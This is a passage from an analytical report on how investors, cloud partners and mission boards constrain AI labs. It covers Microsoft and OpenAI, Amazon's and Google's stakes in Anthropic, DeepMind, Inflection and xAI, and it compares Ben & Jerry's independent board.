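In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its own product on OpenAI's models instead. The CMA lists this among its evidence on Microsoft's contractual rights, but it isn't clear from the public text whether Microsoft refused. The CMA did find that Microsoft's conduct as a supplier of computing had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its models and to work with some companies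 that used other clouds.

Microsoft also seems to have had some power over OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI told the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. The published text omits the name of the right, but the CMA described it as a type of investor protection and thought that Microsoft's possible use of it was consistent with a high degree of influence. Of the documented examples, this one bears most directly on the mission, because the restructuring also settled how much power the nonprofit would keep. The evidence doesn't show that Microsoft asked for the nonprofit to have less power.

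OpenAI's account changed during the CMA's investigation. At first it said Microsoft could not exercise even material influence. By September 2024 it was telling the CMA about Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used it. The relationship may have worsened, but OpenAI was also trying to loosen its contracts by then, and a regulator's concern about Microsoft would have helped it do so. Microsoft had reason to play down its influence.

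There is also plenty of evidence that OpenAI acted independently. In August 2023 it launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses, aimed at Microsoft's customers. It later made a deal with Apple and found new investors. The CMA judged that Microsoft was influential in Altman's return in 2023 but did not drive it.

A more recent dispute shows how a partner can trade away a contract right. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to a $50 billion deal with Amazon. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft considered suing for breach of contract. In April, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in exchange for the removal of the AGI clause. Nobody has shown that the possible lawsuit led to this exchange, but it can only have helped Microsoft's position.

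The uses of influence that the CMA describes all concern sales, suppliers, funding or corporate structure, not pressure to release an unsafe model or shorten a test. That is mildly reassuring, but competition officials look for harm to competitors and would have had little reason to collect evidence about safety reviews.

### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google owns 13.7%, according to the final pre-listing filings, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Both hold only Class N shares, which carry no vote. OpenAI's Class N shares, by contrast, give the Foundation control of OpenAI's board. Amazon has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board, as Mint's *Explained* noted.

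A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon therefore can't vote its Class N shares, but an unaffiliated buyer could. Amazon holds about a third of the class, which implies that Class N is roughly 43% of all Anthropic's shares. Even if the partners sold everything, the founders' share would outvote the buyers on general matters until it expired.

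Amazon bought much of its stake as convertible notes, loans that it can exchange for shares at about $2 or $5 each, when Anthropic was offering shares at $70 to $78. If it converted them all, its stake would rise to 23.8%. A 12% cap limits its conversions, though the cap apparently measures ownership differently from the 14.7% figure. Google has a cap of 14.99%. Each company can waive its own cap, so Anthropic's main protection is that their shares are non-voting.

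Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they still care about its share price. Each $1 rise adds about $1.9 billion to the value of Amazon's stake and $1.8 billion to Google's. Either company could push the price down by selling shares, but it would lose a lot of money by doing so.

By October 2026 Amazon had invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, and Google had invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Google used about $10 billion of its commitment to buy shares at the listing, and its remaining money depends on performance targets. Amazon pays in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A long pause in training could therefore delay new funding as well as sales, although Anthropic might still meet a computing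 capacity milestone during the pause.

In 2024, the CMA decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and that Anthropic's British business was too small for the regulator to review Amazon's stake. Both deals were much smaller then than they are now. When FTC staff published their study in January 2025, Google's publicly reported investment was $2.55 billion and Amazon's was $8 billion.

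### Bills that continue during a pause

Anthropic has promised each of its three cloud suppliers a minimum payment. The amounts in a draft prospectus were about $111 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $31 billion for Microsoft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Two of these figures are higher in the public version. The table uses the public version's amounts and the draft's dates.

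| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | About $16 billion |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | About $11 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | About $7 billion |

Anthropic told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference," and the Amazon contract works much the same way. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon and Microsoft agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them.

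The three minimums average about $34 billion a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reported that Anthropic spent about $9 billion on all computing in the first half of 2026, or $18 billion at a yearly rate. Anthropic has therefore promised three suppliers nearly twice its total computing spending at that rate, and must grow quickly to use what it has bought. It also has $161.2 billion in equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom and has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. Press estimates of the total range from $518 billion to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that they count different things. The higher estimate includes spending that may never happen.

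A short pause in training costs Anthropic little under these contracts, because it can switch idle computers to serving customers. At least two-thirds of its computing in early 2026 went to training, research and internal use, while customers wanted more than the company could supply. The spending minimums also seem to apply to each contract as a whole, so Anthropic could make up for a few weeks of low spending later.

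If Anthropic stopped releasing new models, its revenue would fall once customers lost interest in the old ones. A company that stopped growing would normally buy less computing power, but Anthropic would still have to pay for most of what it had ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. If a year-long pause then halved revenue from its third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year, Anthropic would take in about $34 billion and fall $69 billion short before paying salaries. It could reduce that shortfall somewhat if its SpaceXAI deal still lets it cancel most of the spending with 90 days' notice, as an earlier version did.

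These contracts also shift the financial loss from a pause in training to Anthropic. A cloud company that charged only for use would lose sales as soon as Anthropic stopped training, and would probably complain. With minimum payments, it gets its money anyway. Google also sells competing models and might gain if Anthropic fell behind. Anthropic's directors would face the same pressure to resume even if no partner complained, because their company would still owe the minimum payments.

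### Nearly half of sales through three partners

Customers can also buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, Hindustan Times reported. The share was about 44% for the first three quarters of the year, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*.

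That revenue comes from many separate businesses, so Anthropic doesn't depend on three buyers in the ordinary sense. If Amazon stopped selling Claude, its customers could sign up with Anthropic directly, but some wouldn't, since Amazon offers other models in the same place. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. A partner could do this by recommending a different model to a new customer, and Anthropic's directors might never find out why sales had slowed.

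Amazon and Google would also lose the fees they earn as Anthropic's resellers and reduce the value of their own shares. Anthropic's fees to its resellers rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier.

### Competing suppliers, cash and profit

Anthropic's board is arguably freer than these contracts suggest, because the company has several competing suppliers, a lot of cash and, since the second quarter of 2026, an operating profit.

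OpenAI's history supports the first part of that argument. When it bought all its computing from Microsoft, it had trouble working with companies on other clouds. The CMA found that new investors and the freedom to buy elsewhere made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, and OpenAI has since negotiated an end to the exclusivity. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If Amazon demanded something unreasonable, Anthropic could send new work to Google, but it couldn't move existing work quickly. Its prospectus describes switching as "costly, time-consuming".

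Having rival suppliers protects a board mainly from demands that only one of them makes, such as an exclusive contract or a higher price. It offers less protection when the board wants a safety pause. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all earn fees from selling Claude and own shares in Anthropic, so none of them has much reason to help the company cover the cost of a pause. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it might tolerate a pause, but it would be unlikely to help pay for it.

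Cash gives much better protection. The $132 billion that Anthropic held in June 2026 would cover the three cloud minimums for almost four years with no revenue. The year-long pause imagined above would use a little more than half of that cash. Anthropic's partners supplied a good part of the money, but they can't threaten to withhold what they have already paid.

The profit matters less, because Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of $974 million, on sales of $11.6 billion, would cover about ten days of the three minimums. The cash looks largest now, before most of the computers have arrived. A board could afford a year's pause much more easily in 2026 than after deliveries reach $103 billion a year, unless revenue had grown to match.

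Anthropic has shown that it can pause for weeks while its contracts with Google and Amazon are running. It disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed the initial training of a new frontier model to protect the model better against theft. The delay lasted more than a month, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, and there is no public sign that either company objected. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks in the summer, despite its commitments to Microsoft. No company with contracts of this size has yet tried to stop training for a year.

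## DeepMind, Inflection and xAI: safeguards refused, emptied or dropped

OpenAI's board lost a public fight over its chief executive in 2023. DeepMind, Inflection AI and xAI also had or sought safeguards meant to put a mission ahead of profit, but no director is known to have fought for them. Google refused to give DeepMind more independence, Inflection's staff left for Microsoft, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation without announcing it. The public record is thin in all three cases because private companies and subsidiaries rarely have to explain such decisions.

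### The ethics board that Google agreed to

Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, which relies largely on anonymous sources, DeepMind had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. Hassabis could therefore bargain, and he spent much of 2013 doing so.

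One result was a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It placed any core AGI technology DeepMind might create under a panel called the Ethics Board, so that Google could not take control of it alone. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson this gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another source said all three founders sat on the panel.

On this description, the panel's power over AGI depended on someone deciding that a technology was AGI. OpenAI's clause for cutting Microsoft off after AGI had the same weakness. The contract was also hard to enforce. If Google broke it, DeepMind would have had to sue its only shareholder, and a sole shareholder can normally replace directors who try that. The founders may have had the right to sue in their own names, but neither company has published the contract.

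The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times in the three years after the sale and got one answer on the record. In January 2016 Hassabis said that the board had met and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and discussed confidential matters. DeepMind would not name the members. This secrecy weakened the board, because a member the public can't identify can't easily embarrass the company by resigning.

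### A health panel that could speak but not decide

The only outsider known to have objected at DeepMind sat on a different body, the Independent Review Panel for its health division. DeepMind set up the division in 2016 under Suleyman, and it needed access to hospital patients' records. Suleyman created the panel to oversee the division and filled it with prominent people from British health care and technology.

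Mike Bracken, a panel member, quit in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give members the powers and accountability of non-executive directors, the British term for outside directors, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that the panel was in one respect more radical than a board, because its members owed the company no confidentiality and could criticise it openly.

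In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb DeepMind's health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Two years earlier, Suleyman had promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent, and that the move did not mean other Google products could use the data, so the promise may have been kept in a narrow sense. Huppert was right that his panel could speak freely, but when Google took over the division, the panel did not have the power to decide that Bracken had asked for.

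### How DeepMind's talks with Google ended

DeepMind's leaders also wanted more independence for the company as a whole. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on their negotiations with Google. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. It isn't clear whether this was the board from the 2014 deal with new members or a separate one, or whether the original contract still applies.

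Alphabet had the power to refuse, and its reason was understandable. Its directors owe their duties to its shareholders, who had paid for DeepMind and were covering its losses, so handing control to people who had no duty to Alphabet would have been hard to defend. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and earned £54 million from work for other Alphabet companies.

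A new structure might not have achieved much. DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its research, so its directors would have depended on one large company, much as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

The founders had some leverage. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google didn't want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff later got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave. There is no public evidence that DeepMind's founders made such a threat, and it would have been a poor way to get an independent board, because Facebook and Apple were no more likely than Google to let one control their AI.

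No account of the talks names an outside director who objected when they ended. DeepMind may not have had any outside directors, since a wholly owned subsidiary doesn't need them. The founders had much more leverage in 2013, when they could still decline to sell. They used it to get a contract and a panel, but a class of shares with the right to elect directors would have been much harder for Google to ignore. By 2021 they were asking their owner to give up control it already had, and it could simply refuse.

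*Why I left Google DeepMind*, a more recent account by a former employee, describes months spent trying to hold the company to its promise not to support autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon was pressing AI companies for military deals without restrictions. The former employee asked many people to act, including respected senior figures, and nearly all declined. This is one person's account, and some of those people may have disagreed with the campaign. Still, a director appointed to protect the mission would have been an obvious person to approach and would have had some duty to answer.

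Hassabis has since proposed independent oversight from outside the company. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (July 2026) describes his plan for a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organization that regulates Wall Street under government supervision. Most of its board would be independent. At first, AI companies would voluntarily give it their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities. Later, a model would have to pass these tests before a company could deploy it in the United States. Google could refuse to take part during the voluntary stage, as it refused DeepMind's founders, but not once the tests became a legal requirement.

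### Inflection's staff move to Microsoft

Suleyman founded Inflection AI in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, who was then on OpenAI's board. Inflection was a public benefit corporation that built a friendly chatbot called Pi and said its aim was to create a personal AI for everyone.

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. The hires made up almost all of Inflection's team, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, the company's consumer AI business.

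Microsoft bought a licence to Inflection's technology rather than the company itself. It told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. The licence cost about $650 million, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Cleared of Antitrust Concerns by UK Watchdog Over Inflection AI Ties*. It was non-exclusive, so Inflection could keep using the technology. Microsoft also increased its existing credit line to Inflection and agreed to lend back some of the engineers temporarily for technical support.

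Inflection and its shareholders received a further payment for giving up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring. The CMA's published decision doesn't show how much the investors received or whether they profited, because every sum is blacked out. Microsoft had also invested in Inflection's earlier funding rounds. Hoffman sat on both companies' boards, so he owed duties to both sides of the deal.

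Four months earlier, Microsoft had been ready to hire OpenAI's entire staff. Inflection shows on a small scale what might have happened next. It kept its name, technology and charter, and its directors still had to weigh the public benefit. But the people who had built its models now worked at Microsoft, an ordinary company whose directors had no such duty.

### What Inflection's board could still protect

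Inflection's directors could not stop anyone from resigning, but they controlled two things Microsoft wanted: a licence to Inflection's technology and an agreement not to sue. The CMA found that much of the deal's value came from combining the team with that technology, because the team could then continue its existing plans at Microsoft. Without a licence, the engineers would have had to rebuild much of their own work. Microsoft also paid to remove the risk of a lawsuit, so it presumably took that risk seriously.

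A board determined to protect the mission could have used both to bargain for conditions, such as a promise about how Microsoft would test or deploy models based on Inflection's work. The public version of the agreements contains no sign that Inflection's directors tried, though the CMA withheld some terms from it.

Refusing outright would have meant giving up about $650 million, probably to no purpose. The CMA noted that technology in this field quickly becomes obsolete unless someone keeps developing it. Had the directors withheld the licence, the company would have been left with technology that was losing value and almost nobody to improve it.

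That money was most of what the board had left to protect. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and turned to selling AI to businesses. Its directors could still consider the public benefit when deciding how much cash to return to investors and how much to spend on the new plan. But the original plan of a personal AI for everyone had largely gone to Microsoft with the staff.

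Quite possibly, no director wanted to stop the deal. Pi had a very small share of British chatbot traffic and had failed to build a lasting audience, and the CMA expected Inflection to struggle to win customers from its rivals. A director who cared only about the mission might have thought the team would do more good with Microsoft's money. According to the CMA's decision, Inflection considered other business models until Suleyman told it what he wanted to do (the details are redacted), and then concluded that the deal was right.

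No outside director is known to have objected. The CMA was unlikely to find out whether any had, because its job was to look for harm to competition. It cleared the deal in September 2024, mainly because Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

Inflection's safeguard became nearly irrelevant when the staff accepted Microsoft's offer, although nobody formally ended it. Amazon made a similar deal in 2024, when it hired the chief executive and key employees of the AI startup Adept and licensed its systems, and three US senators called for an investigation of the practice, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. An investigation could make such deals slower or more expensive, but a mission-protecting board would still be unable to stop its staff from leaving.

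### xAI gives up its benefit status

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. Peterson first reported this in *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*. The company's stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* adds that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report.

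xAI ended this status on 9 May 2024, about a year after it began. It made no announcement, and for more than a year hardly anyone seems to have noticed. In May 2025 Fortune (2025) was still listing xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be public benefit corporations. That same month Musk's lawyer described it as one in the lawsuit that accused OpenAI of betraying its own mission.

A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the change in Nevada's company records, and CNBC reported it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes the filings. According to a video summary on Dailymotion, experts pointed out that xAI had never published the expected impact reports. Their absence should have been a warning, but only people expecting the reports would have noticed.

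The campaigners accused xAI of using the status for publicity and then dropping it. The publicity charge is doubtful, since the status only came to light through a journalist's exclusive. The lawyer's mistake in 2025 doesn't prove bad faith either, and may just show how little the status had mattered inside the company. xAI did not respond to questions, so its reasons for dropping the status are unknown. It may have wanted to avoid the paperwork or to simplify later fundraising and mergers.

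The practical loss is also hard to measure. Critics say benefit-corporation status would have been hard to enforce because Nevada law protects companies so strongly from their shareholders. But the yearly outside assessment could have been useful. After the change, xAI began powering a large data centre in Tennessee, which an honest report on the company's social and environmental effects would have had to cover.

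xAI itself had the power to end the safeguard, through its board and shareholders. Unlike OpenAI today, it needed no approval from a mission guardian, and nobody had to warn a state official first. No xAI director is known to have objected, and the reports don't say who voted for the change or how many shares Musk held at the time. A company that adopts a status voluntarily can usually drop it the same way, and outsiders may find out only if they keep checking the register.

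### Who controls xAI now

xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and did not take up benefit status again. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued it at $250 billion, as Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* reported. Both mergers were between companies "under common control", according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for the stock market listing that June. In other words, Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

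SpaceX has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. The Class B holders elect a majority of the board on their own, and all shareholders elect the rest. Before the listing, Musk owned 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of all votes, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. His share of the votes was about 84% in November (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). He can therefore choose every director. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, have no vote on the directors chosen by the Trust.

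Only Class B shareholders can vote to remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. Before the listing, overseers of investment funds objected in a letter that, "as a mathematical matter", he could be dismissed only if he voted against himself (Fortune, 2026), but SpaceX went ahead with the structure.

At least six SpaceX directors, including several venture capitalists and a Google executive, are not employees of the company. Some may well pass Nasdaq's independence test. But if they blocked xAI from releasing a profitable model that Musk wanted to sell, he could replace them all, and they would have no public-benefit commitment in the charter to give them a legal reason to resist.

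Musk now wants to merge SpaceX with Tesla, his electric car company. Each board has set up a special committee to negotiate, and Musk says he has recused himself from the talks. The committees had not agreed on a deal by 3 December, according to *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger* (2026). SpaceX has said that any deal will need Musk's approval.

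## Ben & Jerry's: an independent mission board inside a commercial group

Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker known for its progressive politics, had a mission-protecting board 15 years before OpenAI existed. For two decades the board and the company's owner, the consumer goods group Unilever, mostly kept their disagreements private. In 2021 they began fighting in public, and by early 2026 every independent director had gone. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, treat this history as a warning to anyone who invests in OpenAI or Anthropic. (Jesse Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

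### The agreement of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and kept control through special voting shares after it went public. By 1999 its share price had fallen almost 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. Unilever bought the whole company in 2000 and, to close the deal, agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep its own board of 11, with nine seats for independent directors.

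| Matter | Who decided under the agreement |
|---|---|
| The nine independent seats | The independent directors, who elected their own successors |
| The other two seats | Unilever; one went to the chief executive |
| The chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors in good faith |
| Finance and operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
| The social mission | The board, working with the chief executive |
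| Use of the brand | The chief executive, but the board could block uses that harmed the brand's "essential integrity" |
| Charitable gifts | The board |

An independent director could lose their seat only at the request of a majority of the others, so Unilever, the sole shareholder, seemed to have no way to remove one. But the board could not hire or dismiss anyone, and every employee answered to a chief executive whom Unilever had chosen. Vermont law required the directors to act in the company's best interest, a phrase vague enough to give them wide discretion.

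The board's best result was keeping a factory open in Waterbury, Vermont. When the chief executive proposed closing it in 2008 to cut costs, the directors objected that this would devastate the local economy and conflict with the mission, and Unilever accepted their objection without contesting it. This is the board's own account, from a later lawsuit, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much the closure would have saved.

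### The business in Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under licence since the late 1980s, and sold it in the Israeli-occupied West Bank too. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence at the end of 2022, saying that sales in the occupied territory were inconsistent with its values.

The board did not fully control even this announcement. The chief executive added a sentence saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board told NBC News that this wasn't its position. According to Fried and Reiter, the board could not have withdrawn only from the West Bank, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers because of where they are.

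At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever also lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. It is unclear how much of either loss was due to the board. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and the headline of the article that Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices.

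In June 2022 Unilever settled Zinger's lawsuit by selling him the permanent rights to run the business in Israel and the West Bank under the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand. The board sued Unilever in July, after the sale had closed. The board and Unilever settled in December and the sale stood, so no court decided whether it broke the 2000 agreement.

The directors did win some concessions. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, which the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The board could embarrass Unilever and bargain with it, but could not stop it from selling part of the business.

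### Public statements and the chief executive

The settlement led to a second lawsuit in November 2024. The directors accused Unilever of blocking four attempts to speak about Israel on social media, and later of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's. The two sides also disagreed about the charities. An arbitrator had already found that Unilever acted reasonably when it rejected the first two groups Mittal chose.

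Then the chief executive, David Stever, left in early 2025. The directors say Unilever ousted him for supporting the company's activism, while Unilever says he resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). Even if the directors are right, their legal position was weak, because the agreement gave them a right to be consulted about the next chief executive but no veto. The board of Ben & Jerry's couldn't protect a chief executive it liked, just as OpenAI's board couldn't make its 2023 dismissal of its chief executive last.

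In June 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, which had received about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees had resisted "basic oversight", including requests from its auditors. Greenfield resigned that September from a role that had become ceremonial. According to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), Cohen quotes him as saying that the independence guaranteed in 2000 was gone.

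### Magnum changes the board

In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The 2000 agreement had said that only the independent directors could ask for one another's removal, so as Magnum took over, it instead changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years they had already served. This disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, which left only the owner's two appointees.

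The former directors challenged this in court, but on 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. He found that the 2000 merger agreement gave the independent directors no right to sue on the company's behalf, including over the appointment and removal of directors. They may still challenge the new eligibility rules. The agreement therefore gave the board a mission to protect but left the right to sue over much of it with a company that Unilever, and later Magnum, controlled.

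Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*, describes their experience in civil rights, economic equity, free speech and environmental justice. They look well qualified, but the owner created the vacancies, and the new directors know what happened to their predecessors. Cohen argues that the company added them improperly. According to Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, a spokesperson answered that the appointments follow the merger agreement. The company also signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely.

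By late October the board had five members. Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum* reported that Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to move the company into employee ownership. Magnum would have to agree, but it says the brand is not for sale. Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération* reported that Cohen told the Wall Street Journal he could only try to build public pressure on Magnum to sell.

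Ben & Jerry's still takes public political positions. In August 2026 its staff spelled out "Fudge Fascism" in large letters in Washington to promote a new flavour, and in September the company criticised the Trump administration over postal voting. Cohen's complaint is about whether it can still take "stands that not everybody agrees with", particularly those Magnum disagrees with.

### Why guardians might do too much

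Fried and Reiter call mission guardians who pick their own successors "agents without principals" because, unlike directors whom shareholders elect, they answer to nobody. A company can't solve this with bonuses. It can pay directors for higher profits, but nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to pay for it.

Most critics conclude that such guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much. People who don't bear the losses from a decision can impose a large loss for little gain, and nobody can stop them if they have misjudged their own power. Fried and Reiter use the term "Ben & Jerry's risk" for the worst case, in which guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of their mission.

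Some think that directors pursuing a mission have twice ended up further from what they wanted. Ben & Jerry's directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but Zinger, a licensee who had needed the company's consent to renew, became a permanent owner. OpenAI's directors wanted a chief executive they could trust, but Altman returned to the job, and researchers worried about safety later left the company.

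Investors fight back when guardians cost them money. Unilever bypassed the board to make a sale, cut off funding to Ben & Jerry's charity, and finally spun off its whole ice cream business. Fried and Reiter write that the spin-off ensures these guardians can never harm Unilever again. That slightly overstates the protection, because Unilever kept 19.9% of the spun-off company, Magnum, according to Marrow's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*.

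Future investors can protect themselves by insisting on a shareholder override like the one Anthropic had before its listing. Fried and Reiter call this override a "kill switch". They expect guardians who fear it to avoid extreme decisions, so investors will rarely need to use it. They also predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted such a structure when they founded companies after leaving OpenAI.

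Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch also makes guardians less able to protect the mission, but they doubt that investors would use it when humanity was really in danger. This is the weakest step in their argument, because investors and guardians would most likely disagree about whether the danger was real, as in the Larkfield example. An investor who thinks a model is safe will see the guardians as unreasonable and can remove them with a clear conscience.

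They infer that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gives investors little protection, because the company's directors may put profit second and must ignore it on safety questions. They don't expect another crisis soon, because the new directors were presumably chosen to behave differently from the old ones, and engineers could take a blocked project elsewhere. But nobody in 2000 expected Ben & Jerry's board to fight Unilever over the West Bank, and nobody can predict today who OpenAI's directors will be in twenty years.

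They also warn regulators not to rely on companies to install strong guardians voluntarily. Even if one or two did, it would achieve little, because competitors without guardians would take up any profitable projects those companies abandoned. Anthropic gave much the same reason for withdrawing its promise to pause.

The paper dates from May 2026, before Anthropic's listing. Changing the Trust's powers now requires the support of the founders and employees, so public shareholders can no longer do it on their own, although that ability was supposed to protect them.

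### How far the comparison holds

Ben & Jerry's board sat inside a wholly owned subsidiary and had no power over the parent. Unilever could sell the Israeli business without the board's approval, which is the main reason the mission failed there. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, can block a sale of OpenAI Group. The Ben & Jerry's case is therefore better evidence about mission overseers with weak legal powers than about those with strong ones.

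The law review article *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same company. It argues that the danger is an "unchecked parent corporation", and that owners should owe obligations similar to fiduciary duties to subsidiaries with a social mission. This explains the failure of the mission better than Fried and Reiter do, but their account of the risk to investors is stronger, since even a board with hardly any operational power drew Unilever into years of lawsuits and political trouble. A mission board that controls the whole company could do investors far more damage.

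Fried and Reiter class Ben & Jerry's directors as fully insulated, meaning that investors couldn't remove them. Yet Magnum removed them within about two months of the spin-off. Fried and Reiter respond in a footnote that the legality of the removals is disputed and that everyone had acted for four years as if the directors couldn't be removed. The August ruling, issued after the paper, weakens their point about legality, although the challenge to the eligibility rules is still open. If Magnum wins, the directors will have been protected largely by Unilever's reluctance to try to remove them.

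The missions differ too. Ben & Jerry's board engaged in advocacy, and a public statement has value to an advocate even if it changes nothing else. Fried and Reiter concede, again in a footnote, that taking a stand may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If so, it is harder to argue that they achieved the opposite of what they wanted. A safety board gains much less from objecting to a dangerous model if the company releases it anyway.

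AI investors also have more reason to care about safety than Unilever's shareholders had to care about Ben & Jerry's politics. Unilever's shareholders gained nothing obvious from a position on the West Bank, while an AI catastrophe would hurt AI investors along with everyone else. AI investors may still want to take more risk than the public would, but they and the board have some common ground on which to argue.

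Ben & Jerry's most resembles OpenAI in the vagueness of its mission. Fried and Reiter argue that the Israel decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned causes such as sustainability and philanthropy, and that it broke a requirement to stay "nonpartisan". But the company's articles also commit it to eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities", so the directors had a better case than Fried and Reiter acknowledge. Both sides could find support in the company's mission, and OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity leaves directors even more room to read their own politics into it.

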